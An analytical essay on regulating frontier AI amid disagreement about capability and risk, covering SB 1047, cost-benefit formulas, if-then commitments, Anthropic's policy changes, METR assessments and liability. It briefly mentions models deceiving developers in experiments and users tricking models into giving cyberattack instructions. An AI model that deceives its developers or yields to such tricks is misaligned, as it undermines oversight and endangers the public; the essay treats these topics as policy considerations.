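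Aaronson answered that people were already using the models to write working software, some of which would soon run factories, dams and power stations. Flaws in that software would cause the kind of small disaster that courts deal with regularly. The company that deployed the flawed code would be the first suspect. But if the fault lay with an AI developer that had cut corners on its own safety plan, he saw no reason the developer shouldn't pay. He added that people who think it absurd to expect serious harm from current AI should not mind a liability rule, because it has hardly any consequences unless the harm occurs.

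This persuaded at least one reader, who wrote that it had changed his mind. The surer a sceptic is that the harm will never come, the less he should expect liability to cost. (Whether liability would make a developer who disbelieves in the risk any more careful is a separate problem.)

A commenter called Neil replied that Aaronson had left out half the bill. Companies would have to file their plans in advance, whether or not any harm occurred. If something went wrong, a court would use the plans to judge whether the company had behaved reasonably, and the best defence would be to have done what everyone else did. Neil therefore expected all the companies to file nearly the same plan, and he described four ways this could end.

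| What happens | Neil's verdict, compared with having no law |
|---|---|
| No critical harm occurs, because the plan everyone copied was the right one | Better |
| No critical harm occurs, for reasons unrelated to the law, such as the technology not being very dangerous | Worse, because companies spent money for nothing |
| A company ignores the law and causes a critical harm | About the same, except that the state collects some money |
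| A critical harm occurs although everyone complied | Much worse, because all the plans fail in the same way |

Neil is right about the filing. The law still imposes a burden if the technology turns out to be harmless, as a capability sceptic expects. Another commenter, Hyman Rosen, showed how a sceptic can accept part of Aaronson's point without supporting the bill. Rosen put the risk of an AI catastrophe at exactly zero. He didn't mind making people pay for harm they had caused, though he would hold an AI company responsible only if it had misdescribed its product. He opposed having to register software in advance because he considered it an unconstitutional restraint on speech, an objection that would stand even if AI were extremely capable.

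The text gives some support to the prediction about copying. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered whether its protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers of comparably powerful models, so a cautious lawyer would want the protocol to resemble theirs. But the court would also have weighed the quality of the plan and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks, and none of these factors was conclusive. Ball, by contrast, wanted the comparison with other companies' plans to largely settle who was liable, and feared that otherwise the courts would end up imposing something close to strict liability. If he was right, copying a rival's plan would have done little to protect a developer from liability.

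Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought Neil overrated variety in approaches to safety. Variety helps only if something selects the better approaches, and Kokotajlo argued that the race between companies selects for the worse ones. Under the law, each company would at least need a plan that looked good to outsiders. He admitted that a plan could look good without being good, but preferred this to letting companies set their own standards and judge whether they had met them.

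Neil's list leaves out how likely each outcome is. Without that, it can't tell a legislator which way to vote.

### The break-even condition

Let c be the probability that the capability arrives while the rule is in force, and h the probability that serious harm follows if it does. L is the size of the loss, and r is the share of the expected harm that the rule prevents.

The rule also has two kinds of cost. The fixed cost, F, applies whether or not the capability arrives. (F no longer stands for failed defences, as it did in the earlier formula.) The other cost, T, applies only if the capability arrives, and includes extra safeguards and the benefits people miss when a developer delays or withholds a dangerous model.

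If the capability never arrives, the rule simply loses F. If it does arrive, the rule prevents an average of hrL in losses and costs T + F. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives:

expected net benefit = c(hrL − T − F) − (1 − c)F = c(hrL − T) − F

The rule therefore pays if:

c(hrL − T) > F

In an invented example, the loss is $100 billion, the chance of harm given the capability is 5%, and the rule prevents a fifth of that harm, so hrL is $1 billion. If T is $200 million, the bracket is $800 million. With a fixed cost of $20 million, the rule is worth having if c exceeds 20/800, or 2.5%. Someone who is 97% sure that the capability will never arrive puts c at 3%, and should still want the rule.

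If the chance of harm is 0.5% instead of 5%, the rule prevents only $100 million in expected losses, less than the $200 million it costs once the capability arrives. The bracket is then negative, so no value of c is high enough to justify the rule. Even if the capability is certain to arrive, the rule has an expected net cost of $120 million.

| Chance of harm given the capability (h) | Expected loss prevented (hrL) | After subtracting T | c must exceed |
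|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2 billion | $1.8 billion | 1.1% |
| 5% | $1 billion | $800 million | 2.5% |
| 2% | $400 million | $200 million | 10% |
| 1.2% | $240 million | $40 million | 50% |
| 0.5% | $100 million | −$100 million | No value suffices |

The two kinds of doubt weaken the case for a rule in different ways. Doubt about capability shrinks both terms inside the bracket, the benefit and T, but not F. It can justify rejecting an otherwise worthwhile rule only if F is large compared with what remains, so drafters can answer it by reducing F. Cutting the fixed cost from $20 million to $2 million lowers the 2.5% in the example to 0.25%. A pure liability rule, the kind Aaronson had in mind, has an F close to zero.

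Doubt about risk shrinks the benefit but doesn't change T. Once the benefit is smaller than T, lowering paperwork costs can't justify the rule, and the rule looks worse as the capability becomes more likely. This fits Andreessen, who expects a great deal from AI and opposes new restrictions on it. It also fits Ruth and Daniel, who accepted the same capability but put the chance of harm at 36% and 1% respectively. With the other figures in the example, Ruth would want the rule even if the capability had only a 0.3% chance of arriving. At Daniel's 1%, the expected loss prevented exactly equals T, so he would oppose the rule however sure he was that the capability existed.

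Doubting what AI can do also weakens the common objection that restraint would deprive society of the benefits of powerful AI. If a model can only put words on a screen, society loses very little by waiting six months for it.

A more careful sceptic might expect AI to be superb at medicine but useless for making weapons. She can reasonably fear a large loss, but only from a rule that holds back harmless models along with dangerous ones. SB 1047 would have required paperwork based on a model's size but banned release only if the model posed an unreasonable risk, so companies could have released her medical model. To object on these grounds, she has to show that companies would have held it back even though the bill allowed its release, in which case the lost benefits belong in F.

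### Costs that fall even if the sceptic is right

The direct cost of complying with SB 1047 was probably small. Mowshowitz cited a thinly traded prediction market that gave an 81% chance that a company could buy an audit for less than $500,000. At that price, the invented $20 million would pay for forty audits. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, guessed that safety testing would add less than 1% to a training bill of hundreds of millions of dollars. Both men supported the bill, and neither figure accounts for uncertainty about what a court would accept, which worried Ball more. For example, the bill counted giving "precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure among the ways a model could cause a critical harm. Ball thought users could already trick nearly every model into giving such instructions, depending on how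 a court read the phrase.

Alexander expected the cost to be low partly because every big developer except Meta already did this kind of testing. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, likewise described the bill as putting the largest companies' voluntary commitments into law. But if companies would have run the tests anyway, the benefit is smaller too, because the law prevents only the harm that would have followed from their stopping, or from a company that never started. Supporters who count the cost as small for this reason can't also credit the law with everything the tests achieve.

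The sceptic has a stronger argument about open-weight models. A developer had to take reasonable care over its original model and any modified versions, including those combined with other software. That responsibility passed to someone else only if they spent at least $10 million on further training and used enough computation. Nick Moran, another commenter on Aaronson's post, thought that nobody could test for every such modification, even in principle. Aaronson replied that a developer should not publish the weights if it knows that its model can help start a pandemic and that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards in a day. He considered preventing such a release the intended effect of the law.

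Moran agreed that the law should try to cover that case, but raised a harder one. A developer removes all virology from the training data before releasing its model. An adversary then adds private virology documents and a second, specialised model, and spends hundreds of millions of dollars running the combination. Moran argued that the original developer could have prevented this only by never releasing the weights. Aaronson's example assumes that the model has the dangerous capability, but Moran's model lacked it when it was released. The final text excused a developer whose model had not "materially contribute[d]" to the other software's ability to cause harm. That might have covered Moran's case, but it might not have, since the released model supplied the general reasoning. Given that uncertainty, a company's lawyers could easily advise against releasing the model.

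If the rule led developers to withhold models, users would lose out even if no model was dangerous. Suppose fear of a lawsuit leads one company to withhold a harmless model that would have been worth $380 million to its users. F rises from $20 million to $400 million, and the probability needed to justify the rule in the example rises from 2.5% to 50%. A sceptic could then reject the rule without being close to certain that no model is dangerous. In an August 2024 letter from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, predicted that developers would respond this way and stop releasing open models. Alexander offered to bet that Meta would keep releasing them, at least until its models became dangerous, but the veto left both predictions untested.

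Fixed costs can also entrench large firms, because a small firm has less revenue to spread them over. Seth Finkelstein, who commented on Aaronson's post, feared that big companies would use the law against smaller rivals, who would have to pay lawyers and expert witnesses to prove that it didn't cover them. The bill's text made this less likely, because it relied on the developer's own reasonable assessment of its training costs. Few start-ups would have come near the $100 million threshold, and only a new law could have lowered it. Mowshowitz pointed out that Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, though he had earlier conceded that it might give incumbents some protection from new competitors at the frontier. The greater danger for start-ups was indirect, because many of them build on open models from companies such as Meta and would have suffered if those releases had stopped.

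Lofgren mainly objected that the bill was skewed towards hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial with the same complaint: "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, replied that California's legislature normally considers bills one at a time and doesn't expect any one of them to solve everything. The session had begun with more than 50 AI bills, and about 30 were still under consideration, including several on deepfakes and one on automated decisions. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that in the previous 30 days he had signed over a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks.

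*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports experiments in which 10,800 participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of immediate harm or a benefit. Participants worried much more about the immediate harms, and reading about catastrophe did not reduce that concern. The experiments measured concern after reading a headline, not how legislators spend their time. California's record is more direct evidence about legislators, although it can't show how many other bills would have passed if SB 1047 had never existed.

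Sceptics like Bender and Hanna might also worry that a law against AI-made weapons would lend credence to hype, since a company could boast that the state considers its product powerful enough to be dangerous. This effect is hard to measure, but SB 1047 would have partly remedied it by requiring developers to assess what their models could do and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. If the models were as weak as these sceptics believe, the results could have contradicted the companies' marketing. People who think companies exaggerate have more reason than most to want outsiders to check their claims.

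Ball feared that the bill would lead to further regulation. Each year developers would have to assess, in a signed statement, how their safety plans might fall short, and he expected officials to use these admissions against open models in particular. Aaronson replied to a broader version of this fear that it would count against any AI law. That is true, but the fear could still be justified. If a modest law makes a harsh one more likely, the expected harm from the harsh one belongs in F. A modest law could also make a harsh one less likely. Mowshowitz thought that a catastrophe with no law in place would lead to much worse legislation, and one of the bill's critics in Aaronson's comments wondered whether a minimal law might satisfy the demand for stricter ones.

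### Waiting for evidence

The same critic, who signed as Ilay, compared the bill to regulating the first car makers before anyone had died in a crash. Aaronson replied by asking whether nuclear power should have gone unregulated until its first disaster. Both comparisons depend on how much damage happens before legislators pass a law. If they could pass a good one within a week of seeing a dangerous capability, passing it early would achieve little. In the break-even condition, r would then be close to zero, because the benefit of an early rule is limited to harm that a later one would come too late to prevent.

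Senator Scott Wiener published an outline for SB 1047 in September 2023, and the bill's annual audits would have begun in January 2026, 28 months later. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the length of task that models can complete would grow more than a hundredfold in that time. Wiener seems to have concluded that lawmaking is slower than AI development. His office later announced that he and legislators from other states were urging the leading developers to agree on a pace among themselves at once, rather than keep racing while governments tried to catch up. "Wait for the evidence" is therefore a weak argument against a cheap rule, though it has more force against an expensive one that would be hard to repeal.

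If AI improves fast enough, however, even an early rule may be useless. Aaronson wrote that people who expect AI to improve itself abruptly into superintelligence might find SB 1047 "basically irrelevant". He thought such laws would make the most difference if the dangers grew gradually and governments had time to respond. In the abrupt case, c and h are both high but r is close to zero. Suppose the capability is certain and the chance of harm is 50%, but the rule prevents only a thousandth of the harm. If the loss would be $100 billion, the rule saves $50 million on average and costs $220 million. If the loss is human extinction, L is so large that even a tiny r might seem to justify almost anything, which is a separate problem.

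Believing that AI will become extremely capable can therefore lead to the same vote as extreme scepticism, but it doesn't have to. A commenter called Steve expected superintelligence to kill everyone but still supported the bill, because it might prevent smaller disasters in the meantime and would cost very little if it helped nobody.

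## How can a rule be written when people disagree about what AI will be able to do?

Sceptics of SB 1047 could fairly complain that it would make developers write plans and hire auditors even if no dangerous model ever appeared. A conditional rule tries to address this complaint by imposing its main duties only when a model shows a particular capability. People who disagree about whether that will ever happen can still agree on what should follow if it does.

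### The parts of a conditional rule

Whoever drafts such a rule has to name a capability, choose a test for it, state the duty that follows and decide who judges the result. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in 2025, worked through an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank. He calls the rule an if-then commitment, an idea he helped to develop in 2023. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place and, if necessary, delay release or further development until it does.

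In his example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The model has to replace the human expert an amateur would otherwise need, which takes more than knowing a lot of biology.

The ideal test would give determined amateurs basic equipment and the model, ask them to build and release a biological weapon, and compare them with a group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment. Researchers could instead set laboratory tasks that use a harmless germ but are difficult in similar ways, or have a human expert play the model's part in a chat window, to learn which steps depend most on advice. Most developers use much cheaper tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. These questions are easier than the real task, so a model that fails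 them is probably far from dangerous, but one that passes might still be useless in a laboratory.

Tests can also understate a model's capability if the testers make too little effort, or overstate it if the model memorised similar problems during training. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the duties begin when tests show signs that the capability is near, before there is proof that it has arrived.

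In the example, the developer must reliably prevent even determined users from getting the advice. It must also make it very unlikely that terrorists obtain the model's weights (its trained parameters), because anyone with the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even store it. In 2024, companies mostly made these decisions themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks of this kind, though Google's let the company choose safeguards case by case.

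Karnofsky offered this as a compromise. People who expect the capability soon would get serious safeguards soon, and people who expect it late or never would pay for little beyond the tests. In the break-even condition, the fixed cost falls to roughly the cost of testing. But the offer appeals only to capability sceptics. A risk sceptic who thinks terrorists would fail even with an expert to advise them will object to the safeguards themselves, and she gains nothing from making them conditional on a capability she expects developers to reach.

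### Pausing now or pausing later

Advocates of a halt to AI development face the same choice between a conditional and an unconditional rule. In a 2023 online debate, one participant compared an immediate ban on models more powerful than GPT-4 with a pause that would begin only when standard tests showed a set level of danger. For example, developers might have to stop once a system could do, with 80% reliability, 80% of the subtasks needed to copy itself and survive unaided. They could resume when they had shown that the danger would not materialise.

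One argument for waiting to pause was that safety researchers would have more powerful models to study before the pause, and society would learn from seeing how people misused the weaker ones. Clearer evidence of danger should also make governments willing to pause for longer. A conditional pause also had political advantages, since most people accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and it doesn't ask anyone to give up something they are already doing.

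The same participant granted that an unconditional pause is easier to explain, which matters when a campaigner can get only about five words across to the public. An unconditional pause is also harder to game and less likely to come too late. A conditional pause with a very cautious threshold would address the problem of stopping too late, but it would also be closer to an unconditional pause.

Two standard objections to any pause are that less careful developers may catch up and that progress may leap forward when the pause ends. The participant thought both would matter less for a later pause, in part because progress would be slower by then. The assumption of slower progress now looks wrong, given how fast METR's time horizon was growing by November 2026.

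Another participant worried that treaties and laws would take too long. Climate treaties can take a decade to convene, and even a law passed tomorrow might not take effect for months or years. This is a reason to start negotiating early, whichever kind of pause one prefers, because a condition is useful only if governments have agreed on the duty it triggers before a model meets it.

### Choosing the trigger

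A capability is the most natural trigger for a conditional rule, but legislators can use others. Each of these alternatives can cover harmless systems or miss dangerous ones.

| Trigger | What it measures | How it catches too much | How it catches too little | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested capability | What a model does when testers try to get its best performance | The model has memorised the answers, or the test is easier than the real task | Testers use poor instructions or too few tools | Avoid looking for the capability, or test half-heartedly |
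| Training compute | The number of arithmetic operations used in training | Computing gets cheaper and ordinary models cross the line | A small, efficient model is dangerous | Train just below the line, or count operations favourably |
| Developer spending | A company's yearly outlay on AI research or computing | A big spender makes only harmless models | A small company makes a dangerous model cheaply | Split the company, or book the spending elsewhere |
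| Observed incidents or effects | Accidents, attacks or changes in society, such as job losses | People blame AI for harm that something else caused | The first incident is the catastrophe | Hide incidents, or dispute their cause |

Training compute is useful for writing a rule because a developer can estimate it before training starts, even if people disagree about what the model will be able to do. SB 1047 relied on it for this reason, as a rough proxy for the next generation of models.

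In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy writer who criticised SB 1047, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan explain how quickly training compute weakened as a proxy. In September 2024, the month of Newsom's veto, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly used too little training compute for the bill to have covered it. Such models also do better on many tasks when they have more time to think, which adds nothing to their training compute. A developer could also run dozens of small models as a team without any of them crossing the threshold.

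Even counting the operations is difficult. Developers once used about 99% of a model's training compute on the first stage, when it learns to predict text. By 2025, observers estimated that the later stages used 10% to 20%. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute used to generate artificial training data, repeat part of a crashed run, or try a technique that didn't work. They also imagine a covered model discovering a much more efficient design, which raises the question of whether the law covers a cheap model built to that design. A legislature can answer these questions, but two states may well answer them differently, and companies will prefer whichever answer keeps them under the threshold.

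A rule triggered by the dangerous capability itself would avoid the proxy, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would discourage developers from looking for that capability, since finding it would bring heavy duties. This matters because the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about these models. Compulsory testing could remedy this, but the law would then need another way to specify which companies must test. A capability trigger therefore usually depends on a simpler trigger, such as compute or spending.

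### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would use spending to determine whom a rule covers. Their sample statute applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative. In 2025 they counted five to ten American companies at the frontier, and they expect that list to change much more slowly than the models do. A high threshold also spares start-ups and lets a regulator with few technical staff concentrate on a few firms.

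One argument for regulating whole AI companies, rather than individual models, is that they resemble banks. A drug doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A financial product can become dangerous overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the bank, so regulators supervise the whole bank. Some dangers in AI likewise don't depend on the properties of a single model. A foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor safety. A company might also own a highly capable agent that knows nothing secret about biological weapons and a much weaker model that does, and the danger would come from combining them.

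This approach also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Under a model-based law, a developer might have to report each release, and lawyers would argue over whether a small update counted as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that covered companies instead report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency they have found in any model they train, store or use. Companies would also report major decisions made between these regular reports.

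A company could try to escape the rule by splitting into several smaller companies. Courts and regulators already know this tactic from banking and labour law, and it would be easy to spot with so few companies at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan take another objection more seriously. If dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a rule that applies only to the biggest spenders won't cover those models. They admit they have no very good answer beyond heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

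Triggering duties by spending also loses what made the if-then commitment appealing to sceptics, because a company can spend a billion dollars on a model that turns out to be harmless and its duties would begin anyway. Ball had argued against SB 1047 that policy should react to known facts. His later proposal is consistent with that, because its main purpose is to discover the facts. But whether a sceptic should accept it depends on the duties attached, which Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open. They describe a range from simple disclosure to constant inspections like those in the nuclear industry, and a sceptic could reasonably accept disclosure but reject the inspections.

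### Laws that adjust automatically

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, the law professor Martin Skladany proposes that legislatures write several sets of rules in advance, with the effects of AI determining which set applies. One set, perhaps with extra unemployment benefits and higher taxes on the rich, would take effect if jobs disappeared, and another, with better sick leave and fewer corporate subsidies, if employment grew. Sliding scales could raise or lower taxes as inequality changed. The law would restrict children's access to AI if research showed that it harmed their education, and would give schools more money for AI if research showed that it helped.

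Skladany thinks this would let politicians act without guessing how AI will develop, and let companies know in advance what to expect. He considers voluntary if-then commitments inadequate because they don't bind every company, carry no penalties and leave private companies to decide what is safe enough.

Skladany's scheme works best for gradual effects that governments already measure. Even then, somebody has to decide whether AI caused them, since employment also falls in a recession. For sudden disasters, a rule triggered by harm takes effect too late, so his rules for dangerous models depend on how powerful the models have become, with bans or tighter limits at certain milestones. Those rules are therefore subject to the problems of measuring capability. Companies might also find the rules less predictable than he hopes, since he reassures readers that legislators could always amend them.

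### What happened to the company commitments

Anthropic has the longest record of trying to follow if-then commitments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, paired levels of capability with levels of safeguards. The company described it as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

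The commitments did have some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, mainly against people with modest resources who want chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argues that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without the policy, because the work required cooperation from many teams with other priorities. He led the later revision, so he is judging his own work, but this part of his account fits what the company did.

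The next steps went less well. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped its plan to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. Anthropic (2026) explained that capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". By then its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were too easy to prove that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models appear before such studies finish.

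Karnofsky once imagined that a company would cross a clear line, announce the danger and persuade governments to act. He now thinks this was a mistake. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it couldn't rule out the danger, and more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the danger was real. He fears that a company that stopped work on such weak evidence would seem to be raising a false alarm.

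The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to underestimate its own models. If it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop, at great cost, while competitors carried on. Karnofsky writes that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but the pressure he describes is close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan had predicted eight months earlier, and it arose at a company that had chosen the thresholds itself.

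Anthropic's old arrangement was never quite as strict as the "binary trigger" described in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second version, in 2024, broadened this exception to cover any case in which a competitor was about to reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many people still understood the promise to be binding, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

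Under version 3.0, Anthropic keeps the ASL-3 safeguards whatever its rivals do. It lists the stronger measures as recommendations for the whole industry, publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, and reports on its models' risks every three to six months. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it, reasoning that an honest policy is better than a promise nobody will keep. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions by July. Frequent revisions let a company correct mistakes quickly, but outsiders can't rely much on a condition that the company can rewrite every few weeks.

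### Did the commitments lead to any laws?

Karnofsky's post set off an argument about whether if-then commitments had failed. One critic wrote that "there are no ifs, there are also no thens". He argued that no country had adopted such commitments, that the few companies that tried had regretted it, and that there were still no clear tests. He also thought safety researchers had spent years on evaluations when they could have been urging governments to slow AI down directly, through liability, taxes or limits on data centres. A reader who had previously taken the other side conceded that the critic's view had held up better.

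Karnofsky replied that direct attempts to slow AI had fared even worse. He pointed to California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice, which both draw on the company frameworks. The record partly supports each man. The new laws require developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and such frameworks grew out of if-then commitments. But Karnofsky acknowledges in the post that no government has come close to requiring particular ambitious safeguards, or a pause, when a model reaches a given capability.

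SB 1047, the critic's best example, was partly a conditional rule because it required an assessment before release and banned the release of unreasonably risky models. The critic thought the bill came closest to success, but he wasn't quite right that it didn't rely on capability tests. The bill failed even with these conditional provisions.

Others think the conditions have already been met and everyone has ignored them. One writer proposed "retroactive" if-then commitments. If someone had listed in 2020 what should make developers stop, the list would probably have included a model that behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, at least in experiments, so the writer concludes that companies should pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards.

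The argument is vulnerable to hindsight bias, because its author chose the conditions after seeing which ones models had met. Somebody writing in 2020 would also have had to guess how much danger would come with each one. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that researchers still dispute whether the deception experiments predict how models will behave in ordinary use. That dispute is also a problem for conditional rules. In 2020, "the model deceives its developers" might have looked like a clear condition, but when the behaviour appeared, people disagreed about whether it was the kind they had meant.

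### A threshold met in advance

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI research, which version 3.0 set at a model that could "compress two years of 2018-2024 AI progress into a single year". The company had warned in an earlier version of its share prospectus that it might imminently meet the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the amendment of 10 November, in which Anthropic explained that it had based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in the technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

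Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is going. Companies have good reasons to act on forecasts. If capabilities improve faster than anyone can test them, a company that waits to observe them will always be late. But the sceptic agreed to the conditional rule because it didn't depend on forecasts. He expected the trigger never to occur, but would have accepted the safeguards if it did. If a developer's expectation can count as the trigger, he is back in the original argument about what AI will be able to do.

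The consequences were also much milder than under the old policy, when a threshold like this could have forced Anthropic to pause. Version 3.0 instead committed the company to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap. Karnofsky had predicted that it would be easier to assess risks honestly without such a penalty for a bad result, and within nine months the company declared a threshold met. This doesn't prove him right, because Anthropic's models also improved a great deal in those months.

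The available outside evidence didn't settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential information from inside the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI's help with the research probably accounted for more than half of the speed-up.

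The threshold requires a doubling, but two people could accept every number in METR's assessment and still disagree about whether Anthropic had met it. METR compared current progress with a period ending in 2025, while Anthropic's baseline was progress from 2018 to 2024. If progress was already faster by 2025 than in those earlier years, a doubling since then would more than satisfy Anthropic's baseline. But if only part of the doubling came from AI, the threshold might not have been met yet. The benchmark scale could also cause disagreement. A benchmark can usually show that one model is better than another, but "twice as fast" makes sense only if a ten-point gain means the same amount of progress at the bottom of the scale as at the top.

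### Why the disagreement returns

The problem is likely to grow. Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of METR's November update. Cotra had explained why in March. The best models had solved nearly all the tasks in METR's collection, and the human completion times for the few very long tasks that remained were often guessed rather than measured, so the 12-hour estimate she reported had a very wide range. METR has since added more open-ended tasks. Kapoor, the co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed them and told reporters he wasn't surprised that models fell short on them, according to Newsroom America. He wanted much more work of this kind.

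Some arithmetic helps to explain why a test that is too easy leaves people where they started. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance that a new model can guide an amateur through making a weapon at 2%, and a worried colleague puts it at 60%. They give the model a biology test that 95% of truly dangerous models would pass, but so would 60% of harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is dangerous, given that it passed, is:

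P(dangerous | pass) = 0.95p / (0.95p + 0.60(1 − p))

Here p is each person's starting estimate.

| | Sceptic | Worried colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 2% | 60% |
| After the model passes the easy test | 3% | 70% |
| After the model fails the easy test | 0.3% | 16% |
| After the model passes a strict test, which only 5% of harmless models pass | 28% | 97% |

If the rule applies when a model is "more likely than not" to be dangerous, a model that passes the easy test will leave the colleague sure that the rule applies and the sceptic sure that it doesn't, even though both have reasoned correctly from the same result. A failure would have settled the question for the time being, so easy tests worked well while models were weak. As models improve, more of the harmless ones pass, and a pass becomes weaker evidence of danger. Passing the strict test would raise the sceptic's estimate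 a long way, but still not past 50%.

Drafters can avoid this argument by having the duties begin when a model scores above a set number on a test. Anyone can then see whether the condition has been met. The sceptic and the colleague will still disagree about the test and the score, since the sceptic will want a hard test and the colleague an easy one, but they can have that argument before a company has a finished model to sell.

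The rule must also settle who bears the burden of proof when tests are inconclusive. In 2025, Anthropic resolved its doubts about biological weapons in favour of caution, at a reasonable cost. If the rule required a pause, the same choice would be far more expensive, and a sceptic who had expected to pay only for a few tests would have to pay for the pause as well. If the burden instead falls on those who fear the capability, the developer may be able to put off acting until there is proof that no available test can provide.

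Whoever decides whether the threshold has been met also needs to see the evidence. METR saw more than most outsiders will, but Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR had found most informative, saying it might help competitors. Much of that material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. A legislator can read METR's conclusion but can't check most of the evidence behind it.

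## Does legal liability work when people disagree about the size of the risk?

Conditional rules are hard to apply because somebody has to decide, before any harm occurs, whether a model is dangerous. Liability postpones that decision. Nobody pays unless an AI system injures someone, in which case a court decides who does. The law professor Gabriel Weil wants liability to be the main way of governing AI, and in *The case for AI liability* (2025) he treats disagreement about risk as a reason for it.

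Weil compares liability with two alternatives. A prescriptive rule, such as a requirement to run certain tests, costs money from the day it takes effect, and usually costs more the stricter it is. Legislators who disagree about the size of the risk can't agree on how strict to be, so they may pass a rule too weak to help or strict enough to do damage. An approval system, like the one the US Food and Drug Administration runs for medicines, needs officials who can tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, which is what their expert advisers disagree about. Liability, in Weil's phrase, "scales automatically with risk". A sceptic who expects victims to use the law rarely can vote for it alongside a pessimist who expects them to use it all the time. Aaronson made a similar argument to sceptics of SB 1047.

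Weil also thinks liability makes better use of what companies know. Nobody can yet write down a procedure that makes a very capable model safe, so he would use liability to give companies a reason to look for one. That incentive matters most when the victim isn't a customer. An unhappy customer can switch to a competitor, but an AI agent might wreck the computers of a hospital that never bought anything from the agent's developer.

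### Negligence or strict liability

Weil expects negligence rules to achieve little, because courts ask narrow questions when they decide whether someone was careless. When the driver of a large SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether he was drunk, speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether he could have taken a smaller car. In an AI case, a court would probably ask whether the company followed established safety practices. It would be much less likely to ask whether anyone should have built that kind of system, given how little is known about controlling it.

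Strict liability applies however careful the company was, so it gives the company a reason to consider those larger questions itself. American product liability is often less strict than it sounds, because courts judging a flawed design generally ask whether a reasonable alternative would have prevented the injury, which repeats most of the negligence inquiry. A stricter rule covers "abnormally dangerous" activities. In a 2024 podcast interview, Filan's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said that courts could extend this rule to some AI systems, but he didn't expect them to do so by default.

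The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects how well liability works when people disagree about risk. Whether it was careless to skip an expensive safeguard depends on how likely the accident was, so a negligence case can turn into the same argument about risk that divided the legislature. Under strict liability, the court only has to find that the system caused the harm. Weil's claim is therefore much stronger for strict liability than for negligence.

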